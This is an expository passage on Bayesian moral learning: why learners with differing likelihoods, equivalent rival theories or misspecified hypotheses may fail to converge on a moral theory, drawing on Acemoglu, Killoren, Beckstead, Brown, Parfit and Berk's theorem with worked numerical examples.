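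Acemoglu and his co-authors defend the assumption that the curves never touch zero by considering what happens without it. A learner who is certain that the share must be either 70 or 30 per cent, and who sees 55 per cent of a million people condemn an act, concludes that the true figure is 70 and the sample was unlucky. At some point a reasonable person would instead doubt that 70 and 30 were the only possibilities. They imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers there would impress her, but one with 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard. A moral learner might similarly take unanimous condemnation as a sign of a taboo, or of a single source that everyone is repeating.

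### Why a little uncertainty can leave a large disagreement

Learners who are only slightly unsure of the likelihoods can still end up disagreeing substantially. An example in the style of Acemoglu and colleagues shows why. Ana is 99 per cent sure that the judgements are informative. If they are, she thinks the share of condemnations will be within half a percentage point of 70 per cent under the duty-based theory and within half a point of 30 per cent under utilitarianism. She gives a probability of 1 per cent to their being uninformative, in which case any share is equally probable under either theory. Ben's beliefs have the same form, but his figures are 72 and 28 per cent. Ana starts with a credence of 1/3 in the duty-based theory and Ben with 2/3.

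If 70 per cent of people condemn the act, Ana's duty-based curve is about 9,900 times as high as her utilitarian curve at that point, so she becomes almost certain of the duty-based theory. Ben expected neither range to include 70 per cent, and his two curves are equally low there, so he concludes that the judgements were uninformative and returns to 2/3. If the share had been 72 per cent, Ben would have become almost certain and Ana would have returned to 1/3.

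Ana and Ben can each work this out in advance. Ana is about 99 per cent sure that she will learn the truth and that Ben will not, and Ben is equally sure of the reverse. The gap between their credences starts at 0.33, and both expect it to average about 0.55 in the long run.

Reducing the uncertainty doesn't help. Even if the 1 per cent fell to one in a million, the ranges narrowed, and Ben's 72 moved arbitrarily close to Ana's 70, each would still expect to learn the truth and the other to miss it, as long as the ranges didn't overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model in which the learners are certain of the likelihoods, even the same likelihoods, has models arbitrarily close to it in which this happens. They also prove that as uncertainty shrinks, each learner's confidence of learning the truth always approaches 1. Agreement is harder to secure because each must also be confident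 that the other will learn the truth. If Ana and Ben had exactly the same curves, they would have that confidence and would end up close together.

### How the tails of the curves decide the outcome

A small amount of uncertainty does not always have this effect. In a second version of the model, each learner expects a particular share under each theory but allows for an error of unknown size, and the uncertainty is reduced by shrinking all the possible errors in proportion. Suppose Ana expects 60 per cent to condemn the act under the duty-based theory and 40 per cent under utilitarianism, while Ben expects 80 and 20. Both start with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and the share turns out to be 60 per cent. Ana soon becomes almost certain of the duty-based theory. Ben was wrong by 20 points if that theory is true and by 40 points if utilitarianism is, so his conclusion depends on how much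 more probable he finds the smaller error.

If his errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, Ben finds an error of 20 points about 400 times as probable as one of 40. With a standard deviation of 5 points, he finds it about 26 billion times as probable. He therefore becomes as convinced as Ana as his uncertainty shrinks. But if the probability of a large error is inversely proportional to the square of its size, an error of 40 points remains a quarter as probable as one of 20, however small his uncertainty becomes. Ben's credence then stops at 0.8 while Ana's approaches 1, even though they started with the same prior.

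With small uncertainty, learners agree if the tails (far ends) of the distribution are thin, as in the normal distribution, but not if they are fat, as in the squared example. In this version of the model, the remaining gap still shrinks as the learners' expected shares get closer.

Fat tails seem to describe a moral learner better than thin ones. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that fat tails arise naturally when someone has a thin-tailed distribution but doesn't know how wide it is. A learner is in this position if they have a rough theory of why people condemn things but little idea of how wrong that theory might be.

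### A long period of agreement in the middle

Learners who will end up in permanent disagreement can first agree for a long time. In the earlier version where Ana expects 70 per cent and Ben 72, if exactly 70 per cent condemn the act at every stage, both have a credence above 0.999 in the duty-based theory after 1,000 judgements, because that is too few to reliably distinguish 70 per cent from 72. As the sample grows, the difference becomes detectable and Ben's credence falls. It is 0.995 after 5,000 judgements, 0.92 after 10,000 and 0.67, his starting point, after 20,000.

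Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if two learners would agree when certain of their likelihoods, a middle period of near-agreement can last arbitrarily long if their uncertainty about those likelihoods is small enough. The period can also be short, though. In the paper's example, learners who know the probabilities to three decimal places begin to diverge rapidly after only about 30 observations.

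Close agreement after many shared cases is therefore weak evidence that learners will agree in the end. But no learner has endless evidence, and learners that stop while they still agree never reach the later disagreement. That agreement comes first may matter more in practice than what would happen with unlimited evidence.

### Why moral intuitions are hard to calibrate

Scientists also start out unsure what their instruments' readings mean, but they can often find out. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* compares a moral intuition, the immediate impression that something is right or wrong, to a positive result on a medical test. Doctors can measure the test's rates of true and false positives by giving it to people they already know have the disease and to people they know are healthy. Two doctors who began with different opinions of the test would then have the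 same likelihoods.

To check whether moral intuitions are reliable, we would need cases whose answers we know in some other way. Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, assumes for the sake of argument that there is no other way, and considers what we could then learn by comparing people's answers. Suppose that people who find slavery permissible also disagree with its opponents about many unrelated questions. This may suggest that somebody's intuitions are unreliable, but it doesn't show whose. Killoren notes that an independent source of moral information would change this.

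A second obstacle is that nobody can compare a world where utilitarianism is true with one where it is false, the way a doctor can compare patients with and without a disease. Some scientific hypotheses, such as those about the origin of the universe, have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the usual remedy, which is to judge a hypothesis by how likely it makes the evidence. A theory of the early universe implies what telescopes should detect. Utilitarianism implies that pushing the man is right, but it implies nothing about how many people will think so. A learner has to add a theory of moral psychology to get a likelihood, and the truster and the sceptic added different ones.

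Cases that nearly everyone agrees on, such as torturing a child for fun, allow partial calibration because they would expose a person who answered at random. Killoren discusses an argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath that relies on such agreement. Two women who disagree about abortion probably agree about slavery, lying and cruelty, which gives each some reason to think the other is about as likely as she is to get hard questions right. However, utilitarianism and the duty-based theory give the same verdict in most of the easy cases. A person could get all of them right and still be unreliable in the cases where the theories conflict, which are the ones a learner most needs to interpret.

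### Intuitions as noisy data

Beckstead (2013) argues that moral philosophers should treat intuitions as scientists treat imperfect measurements. A scientist fitting a curve to data considers hypotheses about the phenomenon together with hypotheses about measurement errors. A moral learner would likewise consider pairs of a moral theory and an account of what distorts people's intuitions. Once a pair is specific enough, it fixes the likelihood of the observed intuitions, so learners can disagree only about the pairs' priors.

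Shared evidence can overcome different priors only if the pairs of moral theory and account of judgement make different predictions. Suppose the duty-based theory implies that 80 per cent of people will condemn the push. Utilitarianism comes in two versions. In one, people see the truth fairly well and 30 per cent condemn the push. In the other, a trained reflex leads 80 per cent to condemn it. Two learners both start with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, but one assigns the reflex a probability of 0.1 given utilitarianism and the other assigns it 0.9. If 80 per cent condemn the push, both learners discard the version without the reflex. Their credences in the duty-based theory become 0.91 and 0.53, and further judgements will not change them, because the two remaining pairs make the same predictions.

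Beckstead compares two kinds of error to two faulty compasses. One compass is often wrong, but its errors are independent and average out, so anyone who reads it enough times can find north. The other is biased towards one direction, so repeated readings will not correct it, though it may still be better than nothing. Beckstead argues that moral intuitions resemble the second compass, citing past acceptance of practices such as slavery, psychological research on biases, and the inconsistency of people's firmest moral convictions. Judgements about ten variations on the footbridge case may therefore provide little more evidence than a judgement about one. Judgements about different kinds of cases provide better evidence because they are less likely to share an error.

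He concludes that learners who expect more error should rely more on their priors, including their preference for simple theories and their basic hunches. This may well be rational, but it also makes convergence less likely, because the learners have different priors.

### Debunking arguments as disagreements about likelihoods

Debunking arguments are meant to weaken a moral belief by explaining where it came from, for example that evolution gave people certain intuitions because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Yeo analyses these arguments as proposals to change likelihoods. In his main example, someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in a moral claim and has the intuition that it is true. At first, they think they would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, so their credence rises to 0.9.

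The debunker may then argue that the person could easily have had a different intuition even if the claim were true, because they might have grown up elsewhere. If this lowers the probability of having the intuition when the claim is true from 0.9 to 0.5, their credence should fall to 0.83. The debunker may instead argue that the person would probably have had the intuition even if the claim were false. Raising the probability of having it when the claim is false from 0.1 to 0.5 brings their credence down to 0.64, a larger drop for a change of the same size. If the intuition is equally probable either way, their credence should return to 0.5. If it is more probable when the claim is false (0.8 against 0.3), their credence should fall to 0.27.

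The sceptic in the footbridge case is a debunker of this last kind. Debunking could help the two learners converge if both accepted the same account of the intuition's origin and drew the same likelihoods from it. Yeo shows that a learner's response depends on the likelihoods it used before. A learner that already gave the intuition little weight should not give it less after hearing the account, and one that had given it far too little weight should give it more. So a single debunking account could lower one learner's credence and raise another's while making their likelihoods agree.

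Learners may agree about the origin of a moral judgement and disagree about what that origin implies. Suppose evolution favoured intuitions that promote survival and cooperation. Some philosophers argue that survival and cooperation are generally good, so evolution would have pushed our intuitions roughly towards the truth. Yeo points out that this argument relies on moral assumptions, and that the correlation between what evolution favoured and what is true could still be too weak to justify much confidence. A utilitarian and a Kantian will probably make different assumptions, in which case their disagreement about theories will carry over into their likelihoods.

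Evidence about the brain raises a similar problem. The psychologist Joshua Greene used brain imaging to study trolley cases, and his results suggest that people respond more emotionally to pushing a man than to diverting the trolley with a switch. The philosopher Peter Singer took this as a reason to doubt that anything justifies the different verdicts. Killoren replies that an emotion that comes with a moral impression may be evidence even if simple disgust is not. Watching open-heart surgery disgusts many people without giving them any impression that it is wrong, but the thought of pushing the man does give them that impression. Singer and Killoren can therefore accept the same scans and still assign different likelihoods.

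### Intuitions that beat a coin toss

Killoren examines arguments that a person who follows intuition does no better than one who decides by tossing a coin. He concludes that they fail to show this, but admits he has not shown that intuition does better. If learners all agreed that it does, they would have a shared starting point.

Moral intuitions that were only slightly more reliable than chance would be weak evidence. Suppose each intuition is right with probability 0.501, with independent errors. A learner starting at even odds would need about 570,000 intuitions on average to reach odds of 99 to 1, and a small shared bias could cancel the advantage. Intuitions could also be better than chance across all moral questions taken together and still be systematically wrong about some of them, so the sceptic could accept the overall advantage and still think that intuition misleads people about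 the footbridge case.

Killoren's defence of intuition also leaves room for permanent disagreement. He imagines two isolated tribes. In Lisa's tribe, a disease has killed everyone to whom slavery seemed permissible. In Rick's, a similar disease has killed everyone to whom it seemed wrong. When Lisa meets Rick's tribe, she knows she could only have found survivors who accept slavery, so their agreement is little evidence that slavery is permissible. She did not learn of her own intuition in this way, so Killoren thinks she may keep trusting it. Rick can reason the same way about her. In Killoren's view, they can therefore agree on every fact about both tribes and still rationally disagree about slavery.

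### Agreement on direction without agreement on strength

Learners who agree on which theory each judgement favours may still not converge, because they may disagree about how strongly it favours that theory. Agreeing on the favoured theory would rule out the sceptic's reading of the footbridge judgements, and it would be enough for convergence if every judgement favoured the same theory and none was too weak. But moral evidence is usually mixed, and then which theory learners come to favour depends on how strong they take each judgement to be as evidence.

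A cautious learner puts the probability of condemnation at 0.8 under the duty-based theory and 0.7 under utilitarianism. This learner and the truster agree that every condemnation favours the duty-based theory and every failure to condemn favours utilitarianism. But if 70 of 100 people condemn the push, the truster's odds on the duty-based theory rise by a factor of about 30 trillion, while the cautious learner's fall to 6 per cent of what they were. If the share stays at 70 per cent as more people respond, the two learners will become certain of opposite theories.

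Learners can even become certain of opposite theories from the same evidence. In a case based on another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, two learners agree that at least 75 per cent of people will condemn an act if the duty-based theory is true. If utilitarianism is true, the first expects at most 25 per cent to condemn it and the second at most 0.1 per cent. When 20 per cent condemn it, the first becomes certain of utilitarianism. The second becomes certain of the duty-based theory, because 20 per cent is so far above the 0.1 per cent limit that the duty-based theory explains it better. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that vanishingly small uncertainty can leave a large disagreement even if both learners always treat a higher share of condemnations as better evidence for the same theory. This result is weaker than the one for Ana and Ben, since each learner expects the disagreement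 under only one of the two theories.

The trolley cases are mixed evidence. Most people condemn pushing the man, which favours the duty-based theory for a learner who trusts that judgement. But most people also think it permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, which fits utilitarianism better than a strict ban on killing. Two learners could agree on which theory each judgement favours and still reach opposite conclusions if they weight the judgements differently.

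## Rival moral theories that give the same verdicts

Learners who agree on how to interpret every moral judgement may still fail to converge, because Savage's theorem does not guarantee convergence when a rival hypothesis gives every observation the same probability as the true one does. Such rivals may be common in ethics. Some philosophers hold that every plausible moral theory has a rival that is extensionally equivalent (it gives the same verdict on every possible act) but explains those verdicts differently. If so, moral theories are not identifiable from verdicts, meaning that even unlimited verdicts would not single out one theory.

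### A ban on lying as a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being, but other consequentialist theories rank them differently. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier described how to turn a non-consequentialist theory into a consequentialist one by counting whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences, and ranking outcomes accordingly. Philosophers call this consequentializing the theory.

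Suppose a theory forbids lying in all circumstances. If Cara lies, one consequence is that she has told a lie. This is part of what the world is like if she lies, though it is not an effect of the lie, as a friend's loss of trust would be. Baumann (2025) points out in *Going Algorithmic* that the philosopher G. E. Moore was already using "consequences" this broadly in 1942.

The simplest way to match a ban on lying is to rank outcomes with fewer lies higher. But if Cara can stop Dan from telling two lies by telling one herself, this ranking requires her to lie, which the ban forbids. Counting each of Cara's lies as three of Dan's would fix this case, but Dan would then have to tell two lies whenever that prevented one of hers. So each of them needs a separate ranking, in which the outcomes where that person lies come last. An outcome can rank higher from Cara's standpoint without making her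 life go any better, so her ranking is not selfish.

These rankings still fail if Cara can avoid telling five lies next week by telling one today. The ban forbids today's lie, but one lie by Cara ranks as better than five. Her ranking therefore has to change over time, so that Monday's lies are the worst on Monday and Tuesday's are the worst on Tuesday. S. Andrew Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that, because the ban is absolute, the current day's lies must also be infinitely worse. If all the outcomes in which Cara doesn't lie today rank equally, telling her to produce the best outcome forbids exactly what the ban forbids.

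Conversely, utilitarianism can be recast as a non-consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* turns it into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises the balance of pleasure over pain. Another method is to write a separate commandment for every act that utilitarianism requires or forbids. Baumann concedes that such a list barely resembles a moral theory, and suggests replacing much of it with general duties that can outweigh one another. Not every principle can reproduce utilitarianism's verdicts. For example, a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people could not, since utilitarianism sometimes requires the chosen people to suffer for others.

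### The equivalence thesis and its limits

Douglas Portmore, another defender of the method, claims that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Dreier claimed in 2011 that each plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent and that the two "agree on the deontic status of every act", meaning whether it is required, permitted or forbidden. Each theory gets its own counterpart, so neither claim implies that a single consequentialist theory matches all the others. Both claims cover only plausible theories, and part of the dispute is about which theories that excludes.

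Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that several familiar kinds of theory have no consequentialist counterpart. He treats each option as a choice of a complete possible world. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of worlds, the same for everybody, such that the permissible options in any choice are those that rank highest. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

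- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one stays wrong in any choice that includes the right one.

The ban on lying violates agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world where only Cara lies and one where only Dan lies, Cara must choose the world where Dan lies, and Dan must choose the world where Cara lies.

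Dominance rules out theories that require people only to do well enough, not as well as possible. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option that produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking can reproduce these verdicts, because the option worth 80 would have to rank below the option worth 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

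Consequentializers usually answer the agent-neutrality problem by giving each person a separate ranking, as in the case of Cara and Dan. Brown replies that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. He also shows that if one set of personal rankings fits a theory, others do too. These sets can differ over whether Cara's lie is worse from her standpoint than Dan's is from his, because nobody's choice depends on that comparison.

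This answer matters more to defenders of consequentialism than to moral learners. Brown denies that the personal rankings amount to consequentialism, but they still give the same verdicts as the ban. Whatever the rankings are called, a learner cannot use verdicts to decide between them and the ban, and having multiple rankings only increases the number of theories that verdicts cannot separate.

Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are harder to reproduce. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights will create them if people sometimes cannot avoid violating some right. Dreier responds that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, so the thesis does not cover them. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Each option then ranks below another, so every option is wrong. Brown rejects such rankings because he requires that if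 A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

*Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* (Suikkanen 2020) describes five ways to reproduce moral dilemmas in a consequentialist theory, each with a drawback. One treats certain values as incomparable and forbids any option that is not at least as good as every alternative. If keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable, someone who can spare a friend pain only by breaking a promise does wrong either way. But suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon threatens the friend with 20 years of excruciating pain if you go. The theory treats this as a dilemma too, although almost anyone would say you should stay away. A consequentializer could make the values incomparable only within a certain range, but Suikkanen sees no reason to believe in such a range except that it yields the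 desired verdicts. He concludes that theories with dilemmas do not refute the equivalence thesis, though their consequentialist counterparts may look contrived.

### One theory in two notations, or two theories

Dreier holds that a theory and its counterpart are the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. He draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot to argue that we have no idea of a good outcome independent of our idea of what to choose. Calling the outcome without the lie "better" would then add nothing to the claim that Cara shouldn't lie. If Dreier is right, a learner with a credence of 0.7 in the ban and 0.3 in its counterpart has a credence of 1 in a single theory, and does not disagree with a learner whose figures are reversed.

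Schroeder replies that many non-consequentialists do have an independent idea of goodness. His example, taken from Robert Nozick, is a theory on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice one human for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain to one being can make up for a loss to another, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Someone who accepts this theory has good reason to use "good" only for the happiness, and can then describe some acts as wrong even though they have better results than the permissible alternatives. One of Schroeder's examples of such an act is a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. A single ranking would place this act at best just below the least good permissible act, alongside giving slightly too little to charity. Schroeder suggests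 that theories of punishment and forgiveness may need to treat the two kinds of wrongdoing differently.

Baumann also thinks the theories are distinct, because a moral theory has to explain its verdicts as well as supply them. He follows Dietrich and List, who compare this to underdetermination in science, where incompatible theories can fit all the same observations. He also endorses Portmore's point that if matching verdicts made everyone a consequentialist, they would make everyone a Kantian too. That is a good objection to the claim that we are all consequentialists, but it does not refute Dreier, who accepts that translation works in both directions. Dreier's case depends on the premise about goodness, which he describes as a hunch. Nozick's theory is a fairly clear counterexample, so at least some theories with the same verdicts probably differ in more than wording.

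### Parfit's convergence argument

These counterparts may seem artificial, since philosophers built them to match existing theories. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argues that the best theories from three separate traditions coincide without any such tailoring. Each theory selects a set of principles and counts an act as wrong if those principles forbid it:

- The Kantian theory selects the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
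- Rule consequentialism selects the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
- Contractualism, in the version developed by T. M. Scanlon, selects the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argues that everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best, and that no one's personal reasons outweigh these. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles that make things go best. He also argues that there are no other principles that everyone could rationally will, so the Kantian theory leads to the same principles as rule consequentialism. On his view, nobody could reasonably reject the only principles that everyone could rationally will, so contractualism leads to them too. Parfit compares the three traditions to climbers on different sides of the same mountain, and combines their principles into what he calls the Triple Theory.

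Parfit's claims about reasons are controversial. A parent who could save either their own child or several strangers may well have personal reasons that outweigh the impartial ones. But even if his argument succeeds, Baumann thinks it faces a dilemma about how many theories are left. If there are three, they agree on which acts are wrong but disagree on why, and no further case could settle which explanation is right. Parfit believed that people should give up a view if they have no reason to think it more likely to be true than the views of equally capable opponents. By that standard, Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists would all have to give up their explanations.

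If only one theory is left, most of the traditions Parfit wanted to reconcile would have to be rejected, which would defeat his aim. Consequentialists, for example, would have to abandon their central claim, because Parfit says that the Triple Theory is not consequentialist about why people ought to follow the principles. One could instead treat the three explanations as partial and jointly necessary, but Baumann doubts that Parfit meant this, and Kantians do not normally regard their explanation as only part of the truth.

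Crisp (2020), in *Are We climbing the same mountain*, is also doubtful. He thinks rival theories can agree in practice but very rarely will, and that it is conceptually impossible for them to agree on explanations. A rule to keep promises because keeping them is right requires the same conduct as a rule to avoid outcomes in which one breaks a promise, but for a different reason. He adds that rule consequentialism has been much less popular among consequentialists than act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own outcome. A learner that also considers act consequentialism would still have a rival theory whose verdicts differ from those of Parfit's three.

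### Why verdicts cannot move the learners

Suppose two learners are deciding between a duty-based theory and its consequentialist counterpart. One starts with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the other with 0.3 and 0.7. If both theories forbid an act, and each learner expects 80 per cent of people to condemn it whichever theory is true, a condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and a failure to condemn has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1. The ratio is also 1 for every other act, so after a million verdicts neither learner's credences have changed.

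Evidence against a third theory can even widen the gap. Suppose both learners also give utilitarianism a credence of 0.5. The table shows the effect of further verdicts that reduce that credence to nearly zero.

| | Duty-based theory | Its counterpart | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| First learner, before | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Second learner, before | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| First learner, after | 0.70 | 0.30 | close to 0 |
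| Second learner, after | 0.30 | 0.70 | close to 0 |

The gap between the two learners' credences in the duty-based theory doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, even though their predictions about verdicts were identical throughout. This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. A similar problem arises for a learner that infers goals from behaviour, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

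A learner could still come to favour one of two theories that give the same verdicts if it assumed, for example, that people recognise duties more reliably than they recognise which outcomes are better. It would then treat condemnations as evidence for the duty-based theory. But as with the truster and the sceptic, the difference would come entirely from the added assumption about psychology, and a learner that assumed the opposite would shift towards the outcome-based theory.

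### When the remaining disagreement matters

If a learner gives credence only to moral theories that give the same verdicts, its choices between right and wrong acts do not depend on how it divides its credence between them. The division can matter if the learner also gives some credence to a theory with different verdicts. A common proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to multiply the strength of each theory's case for or against an act by the credence in that theory, then add up the results.

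Suppose the two learners, with the credences they had before utilitarianism dropped out, consider lying to a rich man to get money for a hospital. Lying is better than not lying by 3 units under utilitarianism, worse by 5 under the duty-based theory, and worse by 1 under the counterpart. The first learner's case against lying is 0.35 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.9, which outweighs the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in favour, so it refuses to lie. The second learner's case against is 0.15 × 5 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.1, so it lies, even though both learners give the same probability, 0.5, to the claim that lying is wrong here.

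This calculation assumes a common scale for the three theories, which Vallinder doubts is always available. One could also build a counterpart that copies the duty-based theory's strengths as well as its verdicts. But a learner could not tell from verdicts alone whether that version or the weaker one is true.

The choice between equivalent theories also affects the reasons a learner gives. A learner advising the doctor who secretly vaccinated children might say that she produced the better outcome but owes the parents an apology, or that by her own ranking she produced a worse outcome. Both answers condemn the act, but what she feels and does next may depend on which one she hears.

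Equivalence may also fail when people do not know what their acts will lead to. Brown deliberately confines his analysis to what is right given the actual outcomes. For example, a theory might forbid killing innocent people, while its counterpart gives each killing by the agent infinite disvalue. The two agree whenever the agent knows what will happen. But driving to a hospital carries a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and a tiny chance of something infinitely bad outweighs any finite benefit. If the counterpart requires maximising expected value, it forbids the trip. Schroeder points out that a Kantian may judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, instead of by the probabilities of its outcomes, which could easily permit the trip. The philosopher Seth Lazar accepts the consequentialist form as a tool for extending his own duty-based theory to uncertain cases,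 but the extension requires choices that the verdicts under certainty do not settle.

### Theories that agree only on the cases seen so far

A learner never sees every possible case, so it may be unable to distinguish theories that disagree only in cases it hasn't seen. For example, utilitarianism and Brown's 80 per cent theory agree whenever the best option is far ahead of the rest. If the options produce 100, 60 and 40 units, both theories permit only the first. After a thousand such cases, a learner has no more reason to prefer one theory over the other than it had at the start.

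When the options produce 100 and 85 units, utilitarianism forbids the second option and the 80 per cent theory permits it. A learner with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in its rival assigns a probability of 0.7 to the second option being wrong, while a learner with the opposite credences assigns 0.3. The two learners agreed on every earlier case but disagree about this new kind of case.

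Unlike full equivalence, this problem can be solved by finding cases on which the theories differ. If people condemn the second option with probability 0.8 when it is wrong and 0.2 when it is right, each condemnation multiplies the odds on utilitarianism by four. Five independent condemnations multiply them by 1,024, raising the credence of the learner that started at 0.3 to 0.998. More cases on which the theories agree would not have changed the odds. A learner may not know which of its theories are fully equivalent and which only appear so, and often only rare or novel situations would reveal the difference.

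### Simplicity and explanatory power

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, and *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025) argues that virtues such as simplicity can resolve underdetermination in scientific practice. Simplicity counts against some of the artificial counterparts. "Do not lie" is shorter than a ranking that changes with the person and the time and contains an infinite penalty, and utilitarianism is simpler than a list of commandments for every possible act. But simplicity does not clearly favour any of Parfit's three theories, since each fits in a sentence.

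How simple a theory seems also depends on the language used to state it. Schroeder notes that moral dilemmas need complicated mathematics in a consequentialist framework but may be very simple to express in another. Philosophers of science disagree about whether simplicity is always a virtue. Elliott Sober argued in his first book that it is and argued against that view in a later one, according to a review of his *Ockham's Razors*.

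A Bayesian learner can prefer the simpler of two equivalent theories only through its prior, because their likelihoods are the same. An apparent exception is that evidence can count against a theory for being too flexible. Suppose a learner gives equal credence to the ban on lying and to consequentialism with an unknown ranking, and treats all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of right and wrong across ten cases as equally probable under consequentialism. If the verdicts match the ban exactly, they favour it over consequentialism in general by 1,024 to 1.

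However, the ranking that copies the ban predicted the same verdicts with certainty, so the evidence does not favour the ban over that ranking. The learner prefers the ban by 1,024 to 1 only because it initially gave that ranking 1/1,024 of its credence in consequentialism. A learner that had given it half would prefer the ban by only 2 to 1. Learners with the same prior for simplicity would agree on the odds, but they would have agreed before seeing any evidence.

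Explanatory power could better distinguish such theories if learners had evidence besides verdicts on acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people also judge which outcomes someone ought to prefer. A mother may think that a rescuer ought to save the larger of two groups from drowning, but that she ought to hope he saves the smaller group, which includes her child. People also have opinions about which moral facts explain others. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, whereas many consequentializers think it is wrong because the promiser has reason to prefer an outcome in which they keep it.

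If such opinions are more probable under one theory than under its counterpart, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1, and learners can shift their credences between the two. But to converge, learners would need to agree on what the opinions are evidence for, and the opinions conflict. Schroeder doubts that argument can do much to settle whether the consequentialist idea or a rival explanation is more compelling. A learner taught mainly by Kantians and one taught mainly by consequentialists could therefore receive the same verdicts on every act and still move towards different theories.

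## Learning when the true moral theory is not among the hypotheses

Savage's theorem guarantees that a learner will find the truth, but only if the truth is already among its hypotheses. A moral learner cannot count on that, because the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Each hypothesis also pairs a moral theory with an account of how people judge, so every hypothesis can be false even when one of them includes the true moral theory. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is true. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but that collecting more data generally does not fix misspecification.

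### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where a Bayesian learner ends up in this situation. For a finite list of hypotheses, its credence gathers on whichever one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that actually produces the evidence. If people condemn an act with probability p, and a hypothesis puts that probability at q, the divergence is

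p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For example, if 20 per cent of people condemn an act and a hypothesis predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.335.

The reasoning is the same as in Savage's proof, except that the log odds on one hypothesis over another now change on average by the second one's divergence minus the first's. The odds on the closer hypothesis therefore grow without limit. This holds even if the closest hypothesis is a poor one. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a similar result for much larger sets of hypotheses, under extra conditions.

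### How the mix of cases can decide which theory wins

Suppose the true moral theory forbids harming one person to help several others (type A cases) but permits breaking a promise when this harms nobody (type B cases). The learner has never considered this theory. It considers only theory D, a duty-based theory that forbids both, and theory U, a form of utilitarianism that permits both. Each comes with an account of how people judge, which gives these chances of condemnation:

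| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Theory D | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Theory U | 0.5 | 0.2 |

D is exactly right about type A and has a divergence of 0.335 on type B. U is exactly right about type B and has a divergence of 0.368 on type A. When cases vary, the overall divergence is an average weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) explain in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. The winner therefore depends on the mix:

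| Share of type A cases | Divergence of D | Divergence of U | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.067 | 0.294 | D |
| 20 per cent | 0.268 | 0.074 | U |

After 100 cases with an average run of verdicts, a learner that started at even odds would favour D by about 7.6 billion to 1 on the first mix, and U by about 270 million to 1 on the second. Two such learners could become certain of opposite theories even if they had the same prior and likelihoods and heard from the same population. The favoured theory changes at about 48 per cent type A, so even mixes of 50 and 45 per cent would eventually lead them to opposite theories.

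If the true theory had been on the list, its divergence would have been zero for both types of case. The mix of cases would then have affected only how quickly the learners found that theory, provided that the mix included some cases on which the theories differ. When the list omits the true theory, the choice of cases, such as which comparisons to show annotators, may also determine which theory the learners settle on.

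### Agreement on a false theory

Learners that share both a list and a mix of cases will agree, and may do so quickly. On the mix with 80 per cent type A cases, learners that start with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in D both pass 0.99 within about 30 cases on average. In the white-lie example, where one of the two theories was true, learners with the same starting credences needed about 83 cases. Fast and confident agreement therefore does not indicate that the learners have found the truth.

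These learners also will not notice their mistake. Both keep expecting 60 per cent of people to condemn harmless promise-breaking, no matter how many thousands of cases show that only 20 per cent do.

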